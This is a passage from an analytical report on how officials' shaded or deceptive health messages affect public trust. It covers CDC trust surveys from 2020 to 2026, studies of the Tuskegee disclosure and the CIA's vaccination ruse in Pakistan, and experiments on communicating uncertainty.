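| Harvard: recommendations to improve health | 74% (February 2022), 77% (July 2023), 78% (November 2023), 77% (March 2025), 50% (March 2026) |
| KFF: the right recommendations on health | 66% (June 2023), 61% (January 2025) |

### The summer of 2020

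KFF's polls were poorly timed to measure how the CDC's reversal on masks affected trust. The second March 2020 poll ended on March 30, four days before the CDC started recommending face coverings, and the next reading came five months later. The share with "a great deal" of trust had already fallen from 48% to 43% during March (KFF (2020)), so the decline may have begun before the reversal.

In another survey, researchers from Northeastern, Harvard, Rutgers and Northwestern universities found that 87% of people trusted the CDC in April, the month of the reversal, and nearly 80% did by late summer, according to The Hill's *Polls show trust in scientific, political institutions eroding*. The high April figure makes an immediate collapse in trust unlikely, but people may have learned the motive for the reversal only in June and July, when Fauci explained it.

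The split by party is evidence against the mask advice being the main cause of the decline in trust. Among Republicans, trust in the CDC fell from 90% to 60%, and trust in Fauci fell from 77% to 48%. Among Democrats, trust in Fauci rose from 80% to 86% (KFF 2020). People who later came to favour masks had the most reason to feel betrayed by his early advice, and they were more often Democrats. They may have forgiven him because President Trump was attacking him, but if the advice had destroyed his credibility, their trust in him should have fallen at least somewhat.

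Democrats and independents also lost some trust in the CDC. Republicans started above the national average of 83%, so everyone else must have started a little below it. By September, 74% of Democrats and 70% of independents trusted it, which suggests a fall of roughly 10 points or less, a third of the Republican drop.

Trust in government as a whole was falling. Axios (2020) reported that more than half of Americans trusted the federal government to look out for their interests in late March, but only 32% did by the start of September. That drop was at least as large as the fall in trust in the CDC. In KFF's September poll, 42% of respondents thought the CDC was paying too much attention to politics when issuing guidance.

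### Steady averages, 2021 to 2025

Annenberg researchers asked largely the same people the same question about the CDC and Covid nine times between April 2021 and January 2023. Confidence stayed between 72% and 77%. The panel is a useful check on how the later Covid messages affected confidence, because news that embarrassed the agency broke between surveys.

In June 2021, 76% of survey respondents were confident in the CDC. That summer the agency reported the Provincetown outbreak, which contradicted what its director had said about vaccinated people, and in early September 75% were confident. The figure was 72% in January 2022. In February the New York Times reported that the CDC had withheld Covid data, and in early April the figure was 73%. The margin of error is about 3 points, so a small drop in confidence could have gone undetected, but not a large one. Many people probably never heard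 about the Provincetown outbreak or the withheld data.

Fauci did worse than his colleagues at the CDC, with confidence in him on the same question falling from 71% to 63% over the same period. A shaded message may reduce trust in the person who delivered it more than trust in the institution, though Fauci was also the target of a long political campaign.

The same panel gives a rare measurement of how many people suspect officials of noble lies. In August 2022, the researchers asked whether CDC officials exaggerate the danger of diseases to get people to vaccinate. About 35% thought this was true, 56% thought it was false, and most of the rest weren't sure. The survey also found that 75% were confident that the CDC gave trustworthy information about preventing and treating disease. Since 35% and 75% add up to 110%, at least one adult in ten held both views.

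Average trust held steady while the gap between the parties widened. KFF found that Republican trust in the CDC's recommendations fell from 48% in June 2023 to 39% in January 2025, while 85% of Democrats still trusted them. KFF also says that trust in health agencies and Fauci declined most notably after the Covid vaccines came out, especially among Republicans. This seems to conflict with Annenberg's finding that trust in the CDC stayed flat, perhaps because the two surveys asked different questions.

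The share of Republican-leaning parents who had delayed or skipped some of their children's vaccines doubled from 13% in 2023 to 26% in January 2025. The share of Republicans and people who leaned Republican who thought the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweighed its risks fell from 89% in 2019 to 74% by 2025.

### The reasons people gave in 2022

*Trust In US Federal, State, And Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19* (SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of why people distrust the agencies. In February 2022, the researchers surveyed 4,208 adults and asked each about one agency, chosen at random from the CDC, the state health department and the local one. Of those asked about the CDC, 42% trusted it a great deal for accurate information on Covid. The rest of this group saw a list of possible reasons for not trusting it more and marked each as a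 major reason, a minor reason or not a reason.

| Major reason for lower trust in the CDC | All with less than "a great deal" of trust | Those who trusted it "somewhat" |
|---|---|---|
| Politics influenced its recommendations | 74% | 61% |
| It gave too many conflicting recommendations | 73% | 60% |
| Private companies influenced its recommendations | 60% | 48% |
| It did not do enough to stop the spread | 35% | not reported |

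The 74% is a share of the 58% of adults who had less than a great deal of trust in the CDC. That group includes many who trusted the agency "somewhat" and whom other tables count as trusting it. The 74% is equivalent to about 43% of all adults (0.74 × 0.58), though writers sometimes quote it as a share of the public or of people who distrust the CDC.

Conflicting advice is the reason closest to the mask and vaccine cases. The 73% who marked it are weaker evidence that those messages damaged trust than they first appear, because an agency that honestly updates its advice also contradicts itself. Someone who marked this reason might have meant that officials misled them about masks, or only that the rules kept changing.

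The direction of cause is also unclear. Among people who trusted the CDC a great deal, 79% gave its *clear* recommendations as a major reason, while people with less trust mostly remembered the same advice as contradictory. As with nutrition advice, people who already distrusted the agency may have been quicker to notice contradictions, and SteelFisher and colleagues caution against reading their results as causes. Respondents also chose their reasons from a list that researchers had written, and they may not know why they feel as they do.

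The researchers left political party out of the analysis because others had studied it. This matters because a Republican who disliked the restrictions might have marked "politics" for different reasons than a Democrat who thought Trump had pressured the agency in 2020. Among people with no trust in the CDC, 76% said its restrictions went too far and 57% didn't trust the government generally.

### The fall from 77% to 50%

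By the end of March 2026, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former anti-vaccine activist, had led the health department for about a year, and federal officials had cut the number of vaccines they recommend for children. By then, only half of adults trusted the CDC's recommendations.

| Share who trust the CDC's recommendations | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 77% | 50% |
| Democrats | 92% | 34% |
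| Independents | 77% | 47% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% |

Democrats made up about 43% of the 2026 sample, so their 58-point drop accounts for about 25 points of the overall fall. The share of Democrats who trusted the agency "a great deal" fell from 60% in 2025 to 8% in 2026. Among Republicans, that share stayed about the same, at 17%, so new leadership did not make them much more enthusiastic about the agency.

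The 27 points are probably an overestimate, because the pollsters changed the order of their questions. In 2025, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation asked about trust near the start, before mentioning Trump. In 2026, they first asked people how much they had trusted the CDC before he took office, then whether his new officials had made them trust federal health advice more or less, and only then how much they trusted the CDC now. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, director of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, said this order makes partisan answers more likely (Grabenstein (2026), in *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*).

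The recall question also shows that memory is unreliable on this subject. In 2026, 52% of Republicans said they had trusted the CDC before Trump's return to office, but in a March 2025 poll, shortly after his return, 63% said they trusted it.

Other surveys show a real but smaller fall in trust. About six in ten Americans found the CDC trustworthy in Annenberg's March 2026 poll. Trust in federal advice on childhood vaccines fell from 71% in June 2025 to 60% in March 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* (2026). In KFF's polling, trust in the CDC for vaccine information fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in 2025, and Democrats' trust fell to 64% (Audacy's *Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years*).

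It is less clear whether the damage spread beyond Washington. The Harvard pollsters found that trust in state health departments fell from 80% to 66% and in local ones from 82% to 70%, though neither had come under new federal leaders. But in Research!America's yearly surveys, reported in *How much confidence do you have in each of the following*, the share of people with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in "public health officials" rose from about 65% in 2025 to 71% in 2026. Research!America campaigns for medical research. Its question doesn't name an agency, so many people may have thought of local officials or of officials who had left the government.

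The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation asked people whether they agreed with a series of statements about federal health agencies' work since early 2025. Overall, 55% disapproved of what the agencies had been doing.

| Federal health agencies have… | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let leaders' personal beliefs influence recommendations too much | 68% | 81% | 54% |
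| Focused too much on the wrong priorities | 66% | 83% | 49% |
| Cut programmes too much | 61% | 82% | 40% |
| Made too many decisions without following standard processes | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| Followed the best available scientific evidence | 38% | 19% | 60% |

Oddly, 80% of Republicans approved of the agencies' work, but 54% also agreed that leaders' beliefs had too much influence. Some people tend to agree with any statement, so the levels of agreement are probably a little high. None of the 14 statements was about whether officials had told the truth. The complaints were about whose judgement was behind the advice and what the agencies had cut, so the poll gives no reason to think messages that shaded the truth caused this fall in trust.

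Trust in the agency and acceptance of its older advice have diverged. In 2026, 77% of adults wanted schools to require vaccination, compared with 79% in 2025. The share who thought childhood vaccines were "very safe" fell from 63% to 57%, which was still above the 54% recorded in 2019. It had peaked at 70% in 2022. The rise between 2019 and 2022 suggests that Covid messages did not badly damage confidence in other vaccines across the whole public.

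### How much to blame on shaded messages

The fall in trust since 2025 came mostly from Democrats. In March 2025, 92% of them trusted the CDC, five years after the mask reversal and four years after the exaggerated claims about transmission. Those messages had not driven Democrats away by then, so they are unlikely to have done so a year later. Partisanship and new leadership are much better explanations. In March 2025, 76% of Democrats expected the incoming officials to make them trust federal health advice less, before those officials had done much.

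That forecast could reflect party loyalty or a sound judgement about the people taking over. If an agency becomes less trustworthy because it starts basing its advice on weaker evidence, people are right to trust it less, and officials shouldn't try to persuade them otherwise. Republicans may have reasoned the same way about the CDC in 2021.

Messages that shaded the truth could explain more of the 2020 drop in trust, but not all 16 points. The mask reversal accounts for at most the roughly 10 points the CDC lost among Democrats and independents, and probably fewer, because that drop also reflects everything else that went wrong that summer and their suspicion that Trump was interfering. Among Republicans the upper limit is 30 points, but the effects of the message and the politics are hard to separate. Franker advice in February would have given Trump less to use against Fauci, but he would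 still have had restrictions and an election to fight over.

The CDC's performance in controlling COVID-19 seems to have affected trust less than one might expect. In 2022, only 35% of those with lower trust faulted the agency for not doing enough to stop the spread. Among people who trusted it a great deal, 49% gave its control of the spread as a major reason, while 94% said it followed valid research.

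A reasonable guess is that slanted messages lowered national trust in the CDC by a few percentage points, mostly among Republicans, out of a total drop of at least 25 points since March 2020. The guess could be off by several points either way, because no survey compared people who had heard of the mask reversal or the withheld data with similar people who had not.

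## Two deceptions that were exposed: Tuskegee and the CIA vaccination ruse

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service let black men in Alabama believe it was treating their syphilis, when its purpose was to record what the disease did to them. In 2011 the CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. Neither deception was a noble lie, because neither was meant to help the people deceived. Both became public suddenly, and the news mattered much more to some people than to others. Researchers could therefore compare those groups, which no survey did for the mask reversal, and could study what people did as well as what they told pollsters.

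### How difference-in-differences works

The studies of both events use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers find one group that an event affected and another that it affected less or not at all. They work out how much each group changed, then subtract one change from the other. Suppose news of a scandal reaches some districts and not others, and vaccination rates move like this (the figures are invented):

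| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts that heard the news | 50% | 38% | −12 points |
| Districts that did not | 60% | 57% | −3 points |

The first group lost 12 points, but it would probably have lost 3 anyway, so the method attributes 9 points to the news. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes they would have changed by the same amount if the scandal had never broken, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually check whether the groups were moving in parallel beforehand. The economists Kahn-Lang and Lang (2018) warn that this check is only suggestive, and that researchers should also explain why the groups started at different levels and why that reason would not affect later trends.

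### The vaccination ruse in Abbottabad

In 2010 the CIA suspected that bin Laden was living in a compound in the city of Abbottabad. It wanted DNA from the children there to compare with his sister's, who had died in Boston. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers without telling them about the CIA. They began giving hepatitis B vaccine in a poor neighbourhood in March 2011 and then moved to the suburb that contained the compound. The vaccine seems to have been genuine. It is still unclear whether the health workers obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse on 11 July.

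The Pakistani Taliban had claimed for years that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. The ruse did not support this claim, but it showed that a vaccination campaign could be a front for American intelligence, and the Taliban used this to make their other claims more believable. A religious edict in June 2012 cited Afridi and warned that polio workers could be spies. A campaign of violence that began the following month killed 70 health workers. In 2014, after the deans of twelve American public health schools protested, the White House announced that the CIA would not use vaccination programmes as cover again.

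Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022) estimates how the disclosure and the propaganda affected vaccination, and their 2021 discussion paper sets out the method in detail. They used a government household survey that recorded the vaccinations of 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. Most Pakistani children who get a first dose of polio vaccine get it within three months of birth, so parents of children born in 2010 had usually decided whether to vaccinate before the Guardian's story, while parents of children born after July 2011 decided after it.

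Everyone in Pakistan could have heard the news, so the researchers had no unaffected districts for comparison. Instead, they ranked districts by the vote for a coalition of Islamist parties in the 2008 election, reasoning that parents in districts with more Islamist voters were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's messages. The coalition won only 3% of the national vote but more than 20% in some districts. If the disclosure mattered, vaccination should have fallen more between the older and younger children in districts with more support for the coalition.

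After the disclosure of the CIA's vaccination ruse, the share of children with a first dose of polio vaccine fell by 5.8 percentage points more for each additional standard deviation of district support for Islamist parties. The additional fall was 5.4 points for measles and for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus (DPT). Before the disclosure, differences in vaccination between districts with high and low Islamist support showed no trend across months of birth.

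### What the Pakistani estimate is relative to

The published abstract reports a decline of between 23% and 39%, based on comparing a district where the Islamist parties did better than in 90% of districts with one where they did better than in only 10%. The percentages are relative to the vaccination rate. Only 28% of the children in the sample had a recorded measles dose, so a 39% decline is about 11 percentage points. For DPT, a 23% decline from a 45% rate is about 10 points. The method would not detect a drop that occurred equally in every district because the news put off parents everywhere, so the study gives no figure for the country as a whole.

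The estimate changed between versions of the paper, though some of the change is only in the scale. The first working paper, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2017), as revised in 2018, gave a decline of 9 to 13% per standard deviation of Islamist support. The October 2019 draft, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2019), raised this to 12 to 20%. The final version, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), gives both 12 to 20% and 23 to 39%. These describe the same result, because the larger range compares the 10th and 90th percentiles of Islamist support, which are about two standard deviations apart. The earlier increase from 9 to 13% to 12 to 20% was a real revision, which suggests that the size of the effect depends somewhat on the researchers' choices, though its direction never changed.

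A larger uncertainty is how Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann counted vaccinated children. They counted a child only if the interviewer saw the dose on a vaccination card, so a child whose parents reported a vaccination in a door-to-door polio campaign but had no card counted as unvaccinated. Only 3.6% of parents said they had not vaccinated their children against polio, and that share was even lower in the survey after the disclosure. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think parents over-report vaccination, which other research supports, and they found that the disclosure did not change how many families in different districts had a card. Their reading is reasonable, but the fall in vaccination appears only in the card records, not in parents' reports.

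Other evidence fits a loss of confidence. Parents in districts with more Islamist support became less likely to take a sick child to a formal doctor and more likely to use a traditional birth attendant. Vaccination teams visited those districts as often as before. Each standard deviation increase in Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year, compared with an average of 0.9. The polio data are weaker because they cover only four years and the count for 2011 includes the months before the disclosure.

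The effect of the ruse is harder to separate from that of the propaganda. Vaccination fell more where people distrusted mainstream media, which had covered the ruse thoroughly, and where more people got their news from religious leaders and supported the Taliban. Girls' rates for polio and DPT fell about 3 points more than boys', which fits the rumour that the vaccine was meant to sterilise girls. These patterns suggest that the decline came mainly through the Taliban's messages. But the Taliban had been spreading such rumours before 2011, so the ruse probably made them more persuasive.

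The gap also narrowed among children born after mid-2012, around the time vaccinators began carrying pro-vaccine religious rulings and recruiting local clerics to endorse vaccines. The study cannot show that these efforts caused the recovery, but the damage was at least partly reversible within a year or so.

### The Tuskegee study and its disclosure

The Tuskegee study followed about 600 poor black men in Macon County, Alabama, of whom 399 had syphilis, according to Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*. Government doctors told the men they had "bad blood", and most of the men believed they were receiving treatment. A letter inviting them to a painful spinal tap called it their last chance for a second examination. Penicillin became the standard treatment in the mid-1940s, but the study's doctors withheld it and discouraged the men from seeing other doctors. White (2020), in *More on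 the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, corrects the common belief that none of the men were ever treated, citing published tables that list some who were, including with penicillin.

Jean Heller of the Associated Press broke the story in 1972, and the government stopped the study that year. By then 128 of the men had died of syphilis or its complications, 40 wives had caught it and 19 children had been born with it, according to Tulane University's *Health justice remains elusive 50 years after Tuskegee Syphilis Study*.

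Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, asked whether the news drove black men away from doctors. They expected the people most like the study's subjects to react most strongly, so they compared black men aged 45 to 74 with white men or black women, before and after 1972, at varying distances from Tuskegee. Suppose that after 1972 the death rate of black men rises relative to white men by 5% near Tuskegee and by 2% far away. The 2% could reflect anything happening to black men across the country, so the estimate is the remaining 3%.

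Their results are large. The table gives the change after 1972 for black men who lived one standard deviation closer to Tuskegee.

| Change among older black men | Compared with white men | Compared with black women |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with a doctor per year | 1.29 fewer | 0.97 fewer |
| Death rate | About 3.5% higher | About 7% higher |

The fall in doctor contacts was 20 to 30% of black men's previous level. Black men nearer Tuskegee also became less likely to enter hospital but stayed longer when they did, which is consistent with putting off care until they were sicker. Alsan and Wanamaker calculated that the disclosure cut black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, and a revised version put it at 1.5. In 1980 a white man of 45 could expect to live another 29.6 years and a black man another 25.6, so 1.4 years is about 35% of the gap.

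### Disputes over the Tuskegee estimate

The evidence on trust is the thinnest in this chain. The national survey that Alsan and Wanamaker used asked about trust in doctors only in 1998. As Bill Gardner explains in The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men's health*, black men's mistrust that year was 9 points higher, relative to white men's, for each standard deviation nearer they lived to Tuskegee. Nobody knows whether this pattern already existed in 1971. Gardner also notes that whatever happened in the American South-east around 1972 may not have been the disclosure.

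Aaron Carroll makes a similar point about the map in The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* A circle around Macon County takes in almost exactly the Deep South, where black men's health could have worsened for many reasons. Alsan and Wanamaker tried to rule this out by repeating the analysis as though the study had taken place in each of the other areas in their data. Their estimates for Macon County were larger than 92 to 98% of the estimates for those areas. This is fairly good evidence that Tuskegee was unusual, though a few other places gave results just as large.

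Carroll also doubts that only men would react. Black women knew about Tuskegee too, and presumably talked to their husbands and brothers about it. Alsan and Wanamaker argue that the news alarmed women less because most had already dealt with doctors when they gave birth. Carroll replies that a woman can have a baby and still distrust doctors enough to avoid screening later.

The comparison with black women has another weakness. *Political Power and Mortality* (2025), a study of the Voting Rights Act, found that deaths among non-white men over 50 rose by about 3% in the places the act covered, many of them in the South, while the estimate for non-white women was in the opposite direction. Its tests suggest that Tuskegee is unlikely to explain the rise. If something else was harming older black men but not black women in the same region, it could have inflated the 7% figure. White men's death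 rates rose by a similar proportion, so the 3.5% figure is less affected. The study's finding is uncertain, since it is significant only at the 10% level.

The strongest challenge comes from the economist Robert Kaestner, who reanalysed the data in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024). He accepts that the study could plausibly have created mistrust, but concludes that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and that their article gives no credible evidence that the disclosure raised black men's mortality. Econ Journal Watch (2024), which published the critique, invited them to reply. The figure of 1.4 years is best treated as contested. The effect on doctor visits is more plausible than the effect on deaths, because mistrust would have to lead to missed care, and missed care to earlier death.

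More recent evidence suggests that the memory of Tuskegee still matters. The University of Georgia's *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust* describes research which found that, almost fifty years after the disclosure, black residents closer to Tuskegee were slower than their white neighbours to get vaccinated against Covid. This research also relies on distance from Tuskegee, so Carroll's objection about the Deep South may apply.

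### What the estimates imply for milder messages

The Pakistani study supports one argument against noble lies, that exposing them can damage services unrelated to the deception. Afridi's team gave hepatitis B vaccine, but vaccination rates fell for polio, measles and DPT. If Alsan and Wanamaker are right, older black men likewise avoided doctors who had no part in the syphilis study. Critics of the AIDS campaign and of drug education predicted this kind of spillover but had little evidence of it.

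The damage in Pakistan also depended on groups ready to use the story. In a summary of their work, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann conclude that groups seeking to spread mistrust can magnify events like the ruse. American health officials had opponents too, but Pakistani parents were hearing from an armed movement with its own radio programmes and mosques. The study cannot show how much harm the same news would have done without that movement.

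Neither estimate can be scaled down to predict how much trust is lost over a message like "70 to 75%" for herd immunity. The CIA used health workers as unwitting cover, and the Public Health Service watched men die of a treatable disease. Learning of such things gives people reason to fear that a doctor will harm them, while learning that Fauci shaded a percentage gives them reason to doubt the next one. No study has measured how much trust is lost when deceptions of different severity are exposed, so nobody knows whether the loss shrinks in proportion to severity or disappears below some threshold.

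Both studies also estimate only the harm that follows when a deception is exposed. An official who thinks exposure is unlikely, as the polio campaigners may have, would give that harm less weight, but would need a rough idea of the odds to do so sensibly. Those odds are hard to estimate because deceptions that stay secret are missing from the evidence.

Exposing a shaded message could also have a small effect that goes unnoticed. If it did a tenth of the damage found in Pakistan's most Islamist districts, vaccination would fall by about 1 percentage point. The surveys of confidence in the CDC could not detect a drop in trust that small, but with 4 million American children born each year, a 1-point drop in vaccination would mean 40,000 fewer vaccinated children.

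## Experiments on certainty, candour and trust

Researchers who assign messages at random don't have to rely on people's own accounts of why their views changed, which was a weakness of the survey by Wegwarth and colleagues. Most of the relevant experiments date from the Covid pandemic. They suggest that admitting doubt usually reduces trust in an official only slightly at first, and preserves some trust later if the news gets worse. But one-sided messages sometimes win more support, and hardly any of the experiments involve a lie that is exposed.

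Researchers usually report the results as an effect size called Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If people rate an official from 1 to 5, and the two groups average 3.4 and 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1, then *d* is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With a *d* of 0.34, a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages made no difference.

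### Candour about a vaccine's drawbacks

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested whether health authorities gain anything by glossing over a vaccine's faults. They described a hypothetical Covid vaccine to more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. Some descriptions gave specific good news, and others gave specific bad news, such as that the vaccine was less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine. A third kind was vaguely reassuring, calling the vaccine "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable".

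People who read negative information about the vaccine were less willing to be vaccinated, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, a related study by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, found that candour about the drawbacks put people off barely more than vagueness did. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argues that hesitancy based on facts is at least "reason-based", so officials can still explain why the vaccine is worth having.

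The experiment is better evidence against vagueness than against lying. Specific good news won support, and a confident falsehood would presumably have sounded the same. When the CDC's director said on television that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus", she was being specific and positive. The experiment shows that such a claim can win support, but not what damage it does once people learn that it was wrong.

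Petersen also argues that trust in the health authorities is the most important factor in getting people to accept vaccines, so officials should be willing to lose some acceptance now to keep that trust. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* casts some doubt on this. It reports an experiment with about 1,700 people that created a gap in trust in science between two groups (*d* = 0.49). The more trusting group was no more willing to keep its distance from others or wash its hands, and was slightly less willing to wear masks (0.11) or be vaccinated (0.17). Trust raised during a questionnaire may not work like trust built up over years, and trust in science is not the same as trust in an agency. Still, Director's argument against lying assumes that compliance falls when trust does, and this experiment found no such link.

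### When an estimate turns out too high

The clearest experiment on overconfidence took place in November 2020, before most people had heard how well the Covid vaccines worked. For *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine on the news. Half heard that it was 60% effective and that the country would be able to lift restrictions. The other half heard that it was "between 50% and 70% effective", that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that the country might be able to lift restrictions.

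Everyone then imagined that, a week later, they had found the most reliable research, which put the figure nearer 40%. The researchers asked the same questions before and after this news. The table gives the difference between the two groups as *d*, and in the right-hand column the group that heard the range always had the more favourable view.

| | Gap after the announcement | Gap after the 40% figure |
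|---|---|---|
| Trust in the representative | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Confidence in the representative | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Belief that the vaccine works | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Intention to be vaccinated | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Batteux and colleagues expected the range to put people off at first, but it did not. After people learned of the 40% figure, trust fell in both groups, but further among those who had been given the firm number. The gaps in trust and confidence are much too large to be due to chance, though chance could just about explain the gap in intentions.

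The candid representative was wrong too, since 40% lies outside the range of 50 to 70%, but people forgave the mistake more readily. That is encouraging for officials who worry that a range only helps if it turns out to contain the answer. But the two announcements differed in several ways, including the explanation for the range and the more cautious promise about restrictions, so we can't tell which of them made people more forgiving. The sample was also small, young (average age 35) and 71% female. Participants had little faith in the government to begin with, rating their trust in its handling of Covid at 2.1 out of 5.

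A similar experiment supports this finding. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people a fictitious statement by a public health authority that a new Covid vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, then told them that later evidence had contradicted it. Admitting uncertainty did not reduce trust at first, and it limited the loss of trust afterwards. Studies outside medicine that Batteux and colleagues cite are less consistent. People thought better of intelligence analysts who had admitted doubt before a terrorist attack, but geologists who had done so before an unlikely event did not gain credibility.

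Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a much larger test of the same idea, with 2,165 British adults on 22 December 2020. Some participants read the manufacturer's single estimate of how effective or how safe a hypothetical vaccine was. Others read the estimate with a range around it, and a third group also read why an exact figure was impossible. After answering questions about age, schooling and other personal details, participants read news from the vaccine's first few months in use. This time the bad news fell just within the range. Serious side effects, for example, had risen from an estimated 2 in 10,000 people to 6 in 10,000.

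The range had almost no negative effect at the first stage, except that the explained version lowered people's rating of the vaccine's safety by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, perhaps because it mentioned side effects that might emerge later. After the bad news, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were more willing to be vaccinated than people who had seen a single figure. The result for safety was similar but could have been due to chance.

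The benefit was less consistent than the paper's title, which mentions long-term benefits, might suggest. The ranges did little to protect people's opinion of how safe or effective the vaccine was, which is odd if they worked by preparing people for bad news. The bad news itself did little damage. Willingness to be vaccinated fell by only 0.14 points overall, and 36% of people who had seen just the single figure for safety thought the update was what they had expected. Stedtnitz and colleagues did not measure trust in whoever made the announcement, so their experiment supports candour as a way to keep vaccination rates up, but not as a way to protect an agency's reputation.

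### Informing or persuading

Health campaigns often try to persuade. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive messages with messages meant only to inform. The informative messages included benefits, harms and uncertainties, described the quality of the evidence and corrected common misunderstandings.

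The first experiment, in April 2021, involved 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a Covid vaccine. One group read an abridged page from the National Health Service website that urged people to get vaccinated and called the vaccines "safe and effective". Another read a longer version that added the numbers from a typical trial, the frequency of common side effects, and a statement that nobody knew how long protection lasted. A third group read something in between. In the second experiment, 1,034 people read either arguments for a new nuclear power station, taken from government documents, or a balanced account. Participants rated how much they trusted the information and the people who produced it, from 1 to 7.

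| | Persuasive text | Balanced text | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: the information | 5.28 | 5.39 | 0.08 |
| Vaccines: its producers | 5.16 | 5.28 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear power: the information | 4.70 | 4.92 | 0.17 |
| Nuclear power: its producers | 4.35 | 4.63 | 0.20 |

The differences in the vaccine experiment could be due to chance, but those in the nuclear experiment are probably real. In both experiments, people who started out sceptical trusted the balanced text more. Most people in the vaccine experiment already favoured vaccines, which may be why average trust barely changed. The 14% who were most enthusiastic about vaccines found the persuasive version slightly more trustworthy, though they trusted both.

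Whether people read the balanced or the persuasive text about vaccines made no difference to their intentions. Readers of the persuasive text on nuclear power supported the new plant significantly more than readers of the balanced one, even though they trusted the text less. Kerr and colleagues did not ask people's opinion of the plant beforehand or include a group that read nothing, so the persuasive text may have raised support or the balanced one may have lowered it. Either way, an official who cared only about immediate support would have had a reason to use the persuasive text.

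Neither persuasive text was a lie, and nobody later told the participants what the texts had left out. Trust might have fallen further if someone had.

### When admitting doubt lowers trust

Some experiments have found that candour harms trust. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025), Gretton and Mastroianni, who work on behavioural science for the Canadian government, reviewed this research and concluded that the effect depends largely on the kind of uncertainty.

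People usually react worst to disagreement among experts. In one study, people who read conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer trusted scientists less than people who read consistent messages. The effect was stronger when researchers or their findings disagreed than when a single source changed its guidance. This is mildly encouraging for an agency that has to reverse its guidance, as the CDC did on masks, but in April 2020 Americans saw both kinds of conflict at once.

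Expressing uncertainty in vague words also seems to harm trust more than expressing it in numbers. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website, using topics such as immigration and climate change. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused a fairly small drop in trust in the figures and their source, while numerical ranges did not. In another study, people in Spain read a message from the director of the health ministry about an imaginary flu outbreak and its vaccine. They trusted the ministry less if the message was uncertain, even when it added that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of a health risk.

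A messenger describing the side effects of an acne drug seemed less credible when giving a range than when giving a single number, though a local clinic could give a narrow range without losing credibility.

*The effects of quality of evidence communication* found that people told that the evidence for eye protection against Covid was of low quality trusted the information less, and were less inclined to wear eye protection, than people told it was of high quality. That can hurt a campaign, but people should rely less on weak evidence.

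The meta-analysis *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 28 experiments that compared admitting uncertainty with not mentioning it. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the 28 experiments found none on their own. The result was the same for the seven studies without major flaws in their method.

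An average effect of zero could still include gains among some people and losses among others. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, predicted that people trust a source less when it admits doubt about evidence that fits their beliefs. The vaccine enthusiasts in Kerr and colleagues' first experiment, who slightly preferred the persuasive text, fit this pattern. So officials have the most trust to lose from candour when their audience already agrees with the message, and the most to gain with sceptics, whom public health agencies generally put more effort into persuading.

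### Citing the CDC after it changed its advice

Most of these studies used invented announcements. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) used real changes in CDC advice, in a project of ten experiments with 85,191 American respondents between 2020 and 2022.

In two of the experiments, researchers asked who should wear a mask in indoor public places: everyone, nobody, or only unvaccinated people. Half the sample saw the words "Following CDC recommendations" added to the answer that matched the agency's advice at the time. In June 2021 the CDC advised that vaccinated people did not need masks, and the label raised support for that policy by 6 points, from about 24%. By September the Delta variant was spreading and the CDC was again recommending masks for everyone. The label raised support for that policy by only 1.5 points, from 68%.

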